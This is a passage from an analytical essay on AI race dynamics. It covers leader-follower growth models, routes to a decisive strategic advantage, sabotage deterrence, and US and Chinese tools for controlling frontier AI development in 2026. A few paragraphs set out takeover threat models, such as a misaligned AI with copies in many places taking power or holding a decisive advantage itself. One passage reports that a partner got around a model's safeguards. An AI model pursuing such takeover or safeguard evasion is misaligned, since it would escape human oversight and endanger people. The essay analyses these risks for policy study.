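With *p* = 2 again, suppose a leader starts at 1 and a follower at 0.8. If each uses its own AI, the leader reaches 4 after nine months, when the follower is at 2. If the follower rents the leader's AI and has as much compute, both make the same absolute progress, so the follower is at 3.8 when the leader is at 4, and the ratio between them has fallen from 1.25 to 1.05. Whether a leader sells or withholds its best research AI could therefore matter more than the exact size of its lead when the acceleration begins. Cotra favours requiring companies to sell any model they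 use internally.

The leader has an obvious reason to delay such sales, and a follower would rarely have equal compute. But access to a slightly older model still helps. Chinese developers might get it through American cloud companies or resellers, as they have done for distillation, although large-scale research would require far more use of the model and be easier to notice. Diminishing returns also favour followers, because they can copy or steal some of the leader's ideas, which saves them more work as new ideas become harder to find.

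### Signs that a lead is widening

A follower can stay the same number of months behind a leader while the gap in ability grows. Suppose the leader scores 100, 104, 112 and 128 at the end of successive quarters, and the follower gets the same scores three months later. The lag is always three months, but the gap between their scores on the same date grows from 4 points to 8, then 16. To tell whether a lead is growing, an observer needs both the lag and the two scores on the same date, from tests hard enough that leader and follower still have room to improve.

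The scores should include unreleased models, because a leader could stop selling its best AI when the gap starts to grow. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, and that sustained acceleration appears only when its internal models are included. The tests should also cover more than coding and mathematics. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

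Cunningham and colleagues list figures that developers could reasonably publish:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company
- how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers
- what share of technical advances AI produces

If these figures showed that the leader's AI contributed more to research than its rivals' AI, and by a growing margin, they would give warning before the gap appeared in test scores. Figures from the leader alone would show that it was speeding up, but not whether its lead was growing.

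Pretraining loss could become another shared measure. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but notes that it leaves out the later reinforcement learning stage. Developers also use different test data and divide text into different units, so the two companies' published curves can't show which is ahead. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to measure their models on the same secret text and convert the results to a common unit, such as loss per character.

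The gaps of a few months measured so far are compatible with every row of the growth table. A three-month lead initially makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as the follower whether *p* is 0.5, 1 or 2, and the margins of error on today's indexes could easily hide the differences between these cases. The *p* = 2 case becomes easy to recognise only in the last few months before its singular date, when the leader is already twice as capable as the follower and rivals have little time left to respond.

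## How large a lead would be decisive, and how rivals would respond

A developer that is far ahead in AI still has to turn its lead into power over people who have armies, factories and nuclear weapons. It could try to do this in several ways, most of which require more than intelligence.

| Route | What it needs besides intelligence | Who could use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgrowing the world economy | Factories, robots, raw materials, probably years | A large state or bloc | Others copy the technology |
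| New weapons | Laboratories, test sites, mass production, forces to use them | Mostly states | Time, and discovery by others |
| Disabling nuclear deterrents | Sensors, missiles and interceptors in huge numbers | Only a state with strong armed forces | A few surviving warheads |
| Cyberattack | Computers and a way into the target's networks | A state, a company or a small group | Repairs, backups, offline systems |
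| Persuasion | Access to leaders or large audiences | A state or a company | Advisers, including other AIs |
| Stopping others from building AI | Control of chips, inspectors or force | A state; perhaps a company that buys up chips | Hidden projects and retaliation |

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates public capabilities from covert ones. A state can announce a public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, and still use it, so a threat may be enough. A covert capability, the kind companies would mostly have to rely on, works only while nobody knows about it. If an AI company secretly built a drone swarm, the army could seize the drones as soon as it found them. The company would therefore have to use them without warning, which makes covert capabilities more likely to do harm.

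Cyberattack and persuasion suit a company best because they need little equipment, but neither looks sufficient alone. Very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between states with skilled hackers, according to *Against racing to AGI*. AI may do much better than those human hackers, but victims can still repair their systems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on a leader without an AI adviser but much less well on a leader with one.

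### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson supposes that AI and robots can do all work, so a country can turn its output into more workers. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets bigger. In his model, output at time *t* is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output and *k* is a constant. This is the *p* = 2 case of the growth model for AI research, applied to a whole economy.

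Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and grows by 5% in the first year, while the other starts with 40% and grows by 3.3%. The larger bloc has 75% of the total after 15 years and 92% after 19. A bloc needs more than half at the start to pull ahead, because the remaining countries can trade with one another and grow as one economy. The United States has about 25% of world output. But Britain's share rose about eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

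Davidson's main doubt is whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling to firms abroad. A German manufacturer could use American AI to build better robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban such sales and accept lower incomes at home for a while. He thinks such a ban is most likely if a small group had seized power, or if an American-led bloc set out to outgrow authoritarian countries.

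A single company would have a much harder task, since the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion worth and its robot factories doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He now finds faster doubling more plausible, because an intelligence explosion would by then have given the company far stronger AI. The company's government would still have to let it build an industrial base larger than any country's.

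An economic lead could also become permanent without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated two competing economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some runs, the follower caught up by copying and investing. In others, wide use of AI produced data and profits for building still better AI, and a modest early lead became extreme dominance. The follower gained most from acting while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and never escapes control, so it is better evidence that both outcomes are possible than of how likely either is.

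### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

A nuclear-armed rival can deter conquest even if it is far behind in everything else. North Korea tested its first atomic bomb 61 years after the United States, but it deters attack. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy the weapons before launch, intercept them afterwards, or take what it wants in steps too small to provoke their use.

Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used requires near-perfect success. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. China has about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 30. The attacker would also need to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, and could not rehearse the attack against the real target.

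Intercepting missiles is expensive because the defender doesn't know where they will come from. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18, and about ten times as many to stop ten launched together from one place. Even the Trump administration's optimistic plan for a national missile shield allowed three years for construction. A rival could use that time to build more missiles or prepare to deliver bombs by torpedo or smuggling.

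AI might make all this much cheaper. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth, and that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. If interceptors became that much cheaper, a defender could stop ten missiles for what it now costs to stop one. That would threaten a small arsenal long before it threatened Russia's or China's. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two security researchers, also points out that armed forces take far longer to test and adopt a technology than laboratories take to invent it.

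How well a nuclear deterrent holds may depend mostly on whether its owner also has good AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI to protect and diversify its weapons. Russia has many more warheads but almost no AI industry, so its deterrent might only protect it for a while as its economy fell too far behind to catch up. The deterrents of smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome. A true monopoly on frontier AI would put China in a position closer to Russia's.

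The size of a decisive lead also depends on who holds it. A democratic government cares about its cities, so it would need to be almost certain of avoiding retaliation before using its lead. A smaller lead could be enough for a misaligned AI with copies in many places. As a reader of the essay pointed out, such an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the surviving 1% could rebuild without opposition.

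### Thirty years, three years or a few months

In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses the past three centuries to estimate how large a lead would be sufficient. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claims that the strongest country has several times been at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. The best naval fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860.

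Kokotajlo then assumes that AI will make progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Thirty years of progress at the earlier pace would take 0.3 to 3 years, so a lead of that length should be enough. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over, even with such a gradual takeoff. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later withdrew his argument about how easily a project could keep its lead, but he kept this threshold for a decisive lead.

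The 2019 post also equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at 10 to 100 times the old speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years of progress, and the low end is far short of thirty years. Kokotajlo used the 50-year figure in a later discussion with Davidson under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. There he described the head start that even a small country would need as "Years definitely, months maybe", assuming that nobody would attack or blockade it.

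A more serious problem is that Germany in 1939 had thirty years' worth of new factories and trained soldiers as well as new designs. AI may speed up each of these by a different amount. If research runs 100 times faster but manufacturing only 5 times faster, a six-month lead gives a country designs fifty years ahead but only two and a half years' extra production. It might have plans for an unbeatable aircraft but have built only a handful. This delay matters least for cyberattack and most for missile defence and economic dominance.

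In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner infers a similar threshold from one war, the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally large advantage, because billions of automated researchers might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

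His claim that a lead of months could be decisive applies to a fast intelligence explosion, in which AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. The leader might then shut down enemy forces by hacking, or threaten every opposing official with small drones, even before its AI had spread through the economy. He expects the leader to counter nuclear weapons with better sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors for each missile.

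The Gulf War supports his claim about conventional armies better than his claim that a lead of a few months would be enough. The coalition had spent decades building its weapons and almost six months moving them to the region, and it bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The research group LawAI is unsure whether AI could cancel out nuclear deterrence, and thinks arsenals might be quite resistant. A lead of a few months seems enough mainly if hacking alone can disarm an opponent, or if the robots that build weapons multiply within weeks.

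*Against racing to AGI* questions whether any single step in AI ability would be decisive. If AI ability rises through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability. In the *p* = 2 growth model, a follower three months behind could probably still defend itself three months before the leader's singular date, but perhaps not one month before it.

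The same paper argues that an intelligence explosion makes it less likely that any country gains a decisive advantage, because the country's leaders might lose control of the AI. That is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't address the worry about a single decisive AI, because the AI could hold the advantage itself.

### Christiano's threshold, recalculated

In 2014, Paul Christiano objected that a small team would be too small for its technology to matter. Grace's summary of Bostrom gives his example of a team with a $1 billion budget that becomes 10,000 times more productive. He added in the discussion that this team would still produce a modest fraction of total output. Multiplying the budget by the gain gives $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's output at the time.

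OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the world produces roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows three targets divided by each budget.

| Target | Gain needed in 2014, with $1 billion | Gain needed in 2026, with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| World output ($80 trillion, then $120 trillion) | 80,000-fold | 2,400-fold |
| An eighth of world output | 10,000-fold | 300-fold |
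| World military spending (about $1.8 trillion, then $3 trillion) | 1,800-fold | 60-fold |

Christiano's threshold has fallen from 10,000-fold to about 300-fold because AI budgets have grown much faster than the economy. If the budget tripled in each of the next two years, the threshold would be about 33-fold. These gains are relative to everyone else, so if the company sold its AI and the rest of the world became three times as productive, the company would need a 900-fold gain to reach the same share. Even if it matched a year of military spending, it would lack the weapons that armies have built up over decades.

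A company might need much less than half the world's economy to dominate it if power came to depend on a few sectors. One reader of Grace's summary objected that a project could do so by controlling the world's armies. Christiano replied that AI seemed better suited to production than to war, which needs people and equipment. But he accepted that if what matters changed suddenly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could hold 90% of them once they were revalued. He thought this fairly unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

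AI compute could be such a sector. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 0.04% of world output, but the company used about 11% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If power depended only on the work that AI does, OpenAI would need to get about eight times as much out of each chip as everyone else to match them all. That is far less than 2,400, and a lead of several months during an intelligence explosion might be enough to achieve it. But power also depends on physical work that chips don't do, such as mining ore and guarding borders, so the true threshold is probably between eight and 2,400.

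### Companies, states and coalitions as world governments

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers who might hold such an advantage. Whoever runs the first project to build human-level AI has to decide whose instructions the AI follows when its written rules are unclear or need changing. If a large intelligence explosion follows, that person or board could end up as the world's government without having planned to, and would then choose whether to give power back.

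A private company is the least likely candidate, because its government has far more force, can watch what it does and can take it over once the danger is clear. A takeover would stop the company, but the monopoly would pass to the government. Forethought warns that the resulting government project would start hastily and without other countries.

No authority can seize a government's project, but other countries can bargain with that government. They might threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless they get a copy of the model. The Netherlands could stop ASML's deliveries, for instance. A supply cutoff takes effect slowly, so threatening one is useful long before an intelligence explosion but has little force during one that lasts six months. Davidson thinks ASML could still bargain hard by waiting for the second-placed developer to catch up. Kokotajlo answers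 that a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's data, buy the company or hire away its suppliers.

A coalition of states would be the hardest to resist. It could include the whole chip supply chain, would have more military power than any member alone, and would leave fewer countries outside to object. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies to one country acting alone, because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. It suggests temporary rules, as the satellite organisation Intelsat once had, and fixed voting shares, because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its votes. Adding states makes it less likely that one leader ends up in charge, but also less likely that anyone outside could stop the project if its AI went wrong.

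Countries left behind could form a coalition. Kokotajlo doubts that they could share AI research as easily as they arrange a trade embargo, since research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. That argument was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, because allies can now copy a finished model to one another in hours and pool their chips. He also says that a successful coalition is just another project. That is true, but the coalition's success would change who holds the power.

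Followers could also keep up through theft. *Against racing to AGI* places AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can withstand the best-funded state spies. Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder once AIs replace the staff who could leak secrets. Davidson questioned his assumption that copying would stay at human speed, since followers would have AI to help them. The two then largely agreed that followers could keep pace by copying only if their AI was nearly as good as the leader's, and that AI six months behind might not be good enough.

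### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would act against a rival's AI project they feared rather than wait to see who wins. They could secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every large project is exposed to such attacks, no state would dare try for a monopoly. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it could be stable if states maintained it carefully.

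*Against racing to AGI* takes the idea seriously but finds several weaknesses:

- Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers train powerful AI without huge data centres, so sabotage can delay progress but not stop it for good.
- A leading project may use its AI to fix its own security flaws. If hacking no longer works, only missiles are left.
- A state might bomb the wrong data centre because it misjudged what was running there.
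- The threat works only if all sides believe that advanced AI is dangerous or decisive, and know that the others believe it too.

The last two problems are worse for AI than for nuclear weapons because there is no clear line to defend. A missile launch is easy to recognise, while a model improves a little every week. Rivals have to decide how much progress is too much, and Sytsma's simulations suggest that acting works best early, when the evidence is weakest. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the advantage of being first would push both sides to launch unsafe AI early. This seems most likely where neither side can reliably sabotage the other. Where sabotage is easy, MAIM could provide time for safety research or negotiation, but only some years.

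### How a visible monopoly could provoke an attack

Rivals who believe a monopoly will be decisive have a reason to destroy it. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that they would have to attack before the AI was finished, since afterwards they could no longer resist. They might choose a limited strike on data centres or chip factories in the hope of avoiding a nuclear war. The paper gives three conditions under which rivals might not attack: they don't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or they still expect to win the race. A visible monopoly removes all three. A project that uses a large part of the world's chips and power is hard to hide, and a country that can no longer build frontier AI can't expect to win the race.

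Suppose a rival state considers foreign domination and nuclear war equally bad. It thinks a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project, which would halve the chance of domination, and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. Striking then reduces its expected loss if it puts the chance of domination above 20%. If news of a monopoly raises its estimate from 10% to 40%, it has a reason to strike, even if the new estimate is wrong.

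In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) stress that the perceived threat alone could lead to war. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is, and Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who think it most likely. Other countries may see a company's monopoly as its government's. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

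Patell and Guest propose that the United States convince other countries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows. In the example, if the rival thought there was only a 40% chance that the United States would use its advantage, its estimate of the chance of being dominated would fall from 40% to 16%, and it would no longer attack. Such promises are hard to believe, because breaking them would bring enormous gains and a later president might not keep them. But they only need to lower the rival's estimate enough that it doesn't attack.

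### Adding the reactions to the estimate

The worked estimate put a monopolist's chance of a decisive lead at 0.5, a figure that has to account for how others respond. For illustration, suppose the lead would be decisive in 80% of cases if nobody reacted, and that governments take control of 60% of company monopolies in time. The 0.3 chance of a monopoly then splits into 0.26 for governments and 0.04 for companies. If others stop 40% of the government projects and 50% of the remaining companies, the chance of a decisive lead given a monopoly is (0.26 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 0.3, or about 0.47.

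If governments took over 90% of company monopolies, the chance of a decisive lead would rise only slightly, to 0.48, because seizure moves the lead to a stronger owner. Foreign resistance matters far more. If foreign rivals stopped 70% of government projects, the chance of a decisive lead would fall to 0.26, and the total chance of a single decisive AI would fall from about 0.084 to 0.059. How much safer the world would be also depends on how rivals stopped the projects, which these figures don't reflect. Sharing a model would lower them as much as a missile strike on a data centre.

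## How a government could bring AI development under its sole control

To have a monopoly on AI development, a government needs control of its own frontier developers and a lead over all foreign ones. The United States is the main candidate, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute. In 2026 its government showed that it could keep a finished model off the market, which is a much smaller power than control over development. The table lists the tools it could use, roughly from weakest to strongest.

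| Tool | Legal basis in the United States | What it leaves outside |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and security clearances | Procurement rules, contract terms, the president's control of secrets | Developers that can do without government work |
| Licensing of releases | No statute so far | Training and internal use |
| Export controls on chips and models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign developers that already have chips |
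| Limits on open weights | Export law in a few situations, otherwise a new statute | Copies already downloaded, foreign publishers |
| Compulsory orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Ownership and most research decisions |
| Pooled compute | The same act in part, otherwise a new statute | Staff, methods and data centres abroad |
| Nationalisation | A new statute, with compensation | Foreign developers, staff who leave |

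### Contracts and clearances

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that won't cooperate. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) explains how this can become a mandate without a new law. An agency might first favour bidders whose models have gone through government tests, and later refuse all others. FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was later written into law. Such conditions also affect companies that never deal with the government, because contractors pass them on to their suppliers.

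Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that this tool is fairly weak against a successful company. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the administration told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter, so the dispute evidently didn't cripple the company. But other developers saw how the government might punish them if they defied it.

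The government can control who does classified work because a developer needs security clearances for its buildings and staff. Judges have rarely questioned a refusal to grant one since a Supreme Court decision in 1988. Clearances currently matter only to developers that want classified contracts, but if the government classified frontier AI research, officials could choose who was allowed to do it.

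### The events of June and July 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on early government access to AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. According to Tillipman, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it began, after objections from technology leaders and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington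 think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration still had little interest in regulating the industry.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

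*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the different reasons the two sides gave for the clash. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities from other companies.

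On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk analysts at RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

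### Why some call this licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, and gives the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A licensing authority sets standards, decides who gets early access and says when a product may go on sale. The administration was doing all three by July, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose. Developers will find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release when the government has just forced a competitor's best models off the market.

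Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Conner worries that a president could give one political party's campaign early access to a model, or hold up a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank further to the right, also calls the arrangement involuntary in practice.

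Conner's description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. It is less clear that the system could withstand a developer that refused to cooperate and had time to sue. Another Just Security article on the order argues that courts would immediately block a permit scheme that no statute authorizes.

Licensing several companies is different from having a monopoly. If three developers need permission to release a model, each can still train any model it likes, use it in its own research and decide whose instructions it follows. If the government refuses one of them, the other two can continue their work. Requiring a licence to train models would give officials much more power, because they could refuse every developer but one, or demand a copy of the model as a condition of approval.

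A release licence could still lead to sole government control of AI development. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions. The June letter also affected development directly by cutting off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the company's best models.

### Export controls on models and chips

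The Commerce Department can impose export controls quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product.

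The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One allows the government to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The second ground fits the rule poorly, because the rule also covered Canadians.

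Export law gives the Commerce Department a stronger case for controlling a model's weights than for controlling its use. A customer who sends questions to Claude never receives the weights, which stay on the developer's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department also lacked a ready-made category for model weights, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

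A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls lasted only eighteen days, so courts had little time to examine any of this. Other agencies also did not have to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the export control bureau told Congress there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

Controls on chips are meant instead to hold back foreign developers. A separate Lawfare article treats them as a cautionary tale, because Chinese developers have moved closer to the frontier despite three years of tightening. It also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. That figure reflects price and popularity more than the ability to build frontier AI. Chinese companies still own little of the world's AI compute,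 so the controls have probably kept them short of chips without keeping them far behind. The shortage could matter more once developers need chips to run automated researchers as well as experiments.

### Limits on open weights

A government that wants sole control has to deal with models that anyone can download. A ban on publishing new weights would stop American companies from adding to the supply, but it couldn't remove existing copies or bind a publisher in Beijing. An American ban would not have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. The most obvious one is before publication. Officials could also press the cloud companies that host foreign models for American customers.

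Such a ban would face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, the way programmers read source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are protected and recommends building speech protections into any licensing law regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

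Even a successful ban on open-weight models would help a monopoly less than it might seem, because these models are already some months behind the best closed ones. The ban would mainly hurt universities and small companies, which would have to rent access to the leading developers' models or use foreign ones.

### Orders, pooled compute and public ownership

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report large training runs, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic in early 2026 that he could invoke it. The government could probably use the act to demand first use of a data centre, but it is much less certain that the government could make a developer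 retrain a model to its wishes.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) goes further and proposes using the act to nationalise AI companies without paying their owners. The act is a poor tool for that because Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because no law authorised the seizure.

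Legislation can give a government control of a private industry. The US government ran the railways from December 1917 to March 1920, while the owners kept their shares and received rent. The closest precedent for a monopoly on a technology is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the only lawful owner of the material for nuclear bombs. Private companies could not own such material until 1964. A similar law for AI might forbid anyone but the government from owning more than a certain number of AI chips in one place.

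Pooling compute would change the balance between projects even without a change of ownership. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. A single project with all of that compute would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI and about 38% of the world's working total. It could have divided the chips among experiments, which already take up much of a developer's research compute. It could not have used them all for one training run, because they are spread over many sites and include incompatible designs from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

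### How China directs its companies

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering certain generative AI services to the Chinese public. The James Madison Institute says registration turned into licensing, and that the government can now veto both the products and the content they are allowed to produce. The rules don't apply to AI that a company develops but doesn't release, so as written they leave out much the same activity as the American system.

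In practice the Chinese government has more ways to influence what happens inside a company. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Authorities reportedly told leading AI entrepreneurs in 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States. A Chinese company that challenged such instructions in court would have little chance of winning.

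China could therefore merge its developers faster than the United States could. So far it has let Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others compete, and several of them publish their weights, which puts those models beyond anyone's control. A merger would not give China a monopoly while American developers remained ahead. It might help China catch up by pooling scarce chips, but China would lose the competition that has helped it so far.

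### What the proposed national projects would merge

People use the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" for plans that have little in common. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies. Such a project would merge their staff, methods and compute, and of these plans it comes closest to a monopoly on AI development.

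The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI in November 2024. The plan was much more modest than its name suggests. The government would sign long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and their suppliers would have to put AI orders first. The companies would stay separate, so the plan could strengthen several competitors.

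*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites that recommendation and argues for government involvement on security grounds. It says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories. If that is right, merging them hastily would expose every company's secrets to the spies already inside any of them.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, connects AI with the supercomputers and laboratories of the Department of Energy. Official descriptions compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese article on the programme's launch, the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The projects apply AI to fields such as fusion and new materials. The federal commitment of more than $5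 billion is about a tenth of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. The mission shares laboratories and computing time but does not give the government control of the frontier developers.

The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force announced in October 2026, doesn't merge anything either. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes plans to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has told developers to report incidents.

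Calls for public ownership grew over the same year. By June, American officials were considering a stake in AI companies, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026). Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) argues that critics of such stakes overlook their civic benefits. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the calls as the demand for political control that comes with every major technology. Both sides tend to treat ownership as closer to control than it is. The government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025 without getting a seat on its board. A 10% stake in each of five developers would bring in money if they did well, but the developers could keep competing as before. Ackerman's plan would transfer the companies themselves, and the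 government could then merge them or run them separately.

### How strong the obstacles are

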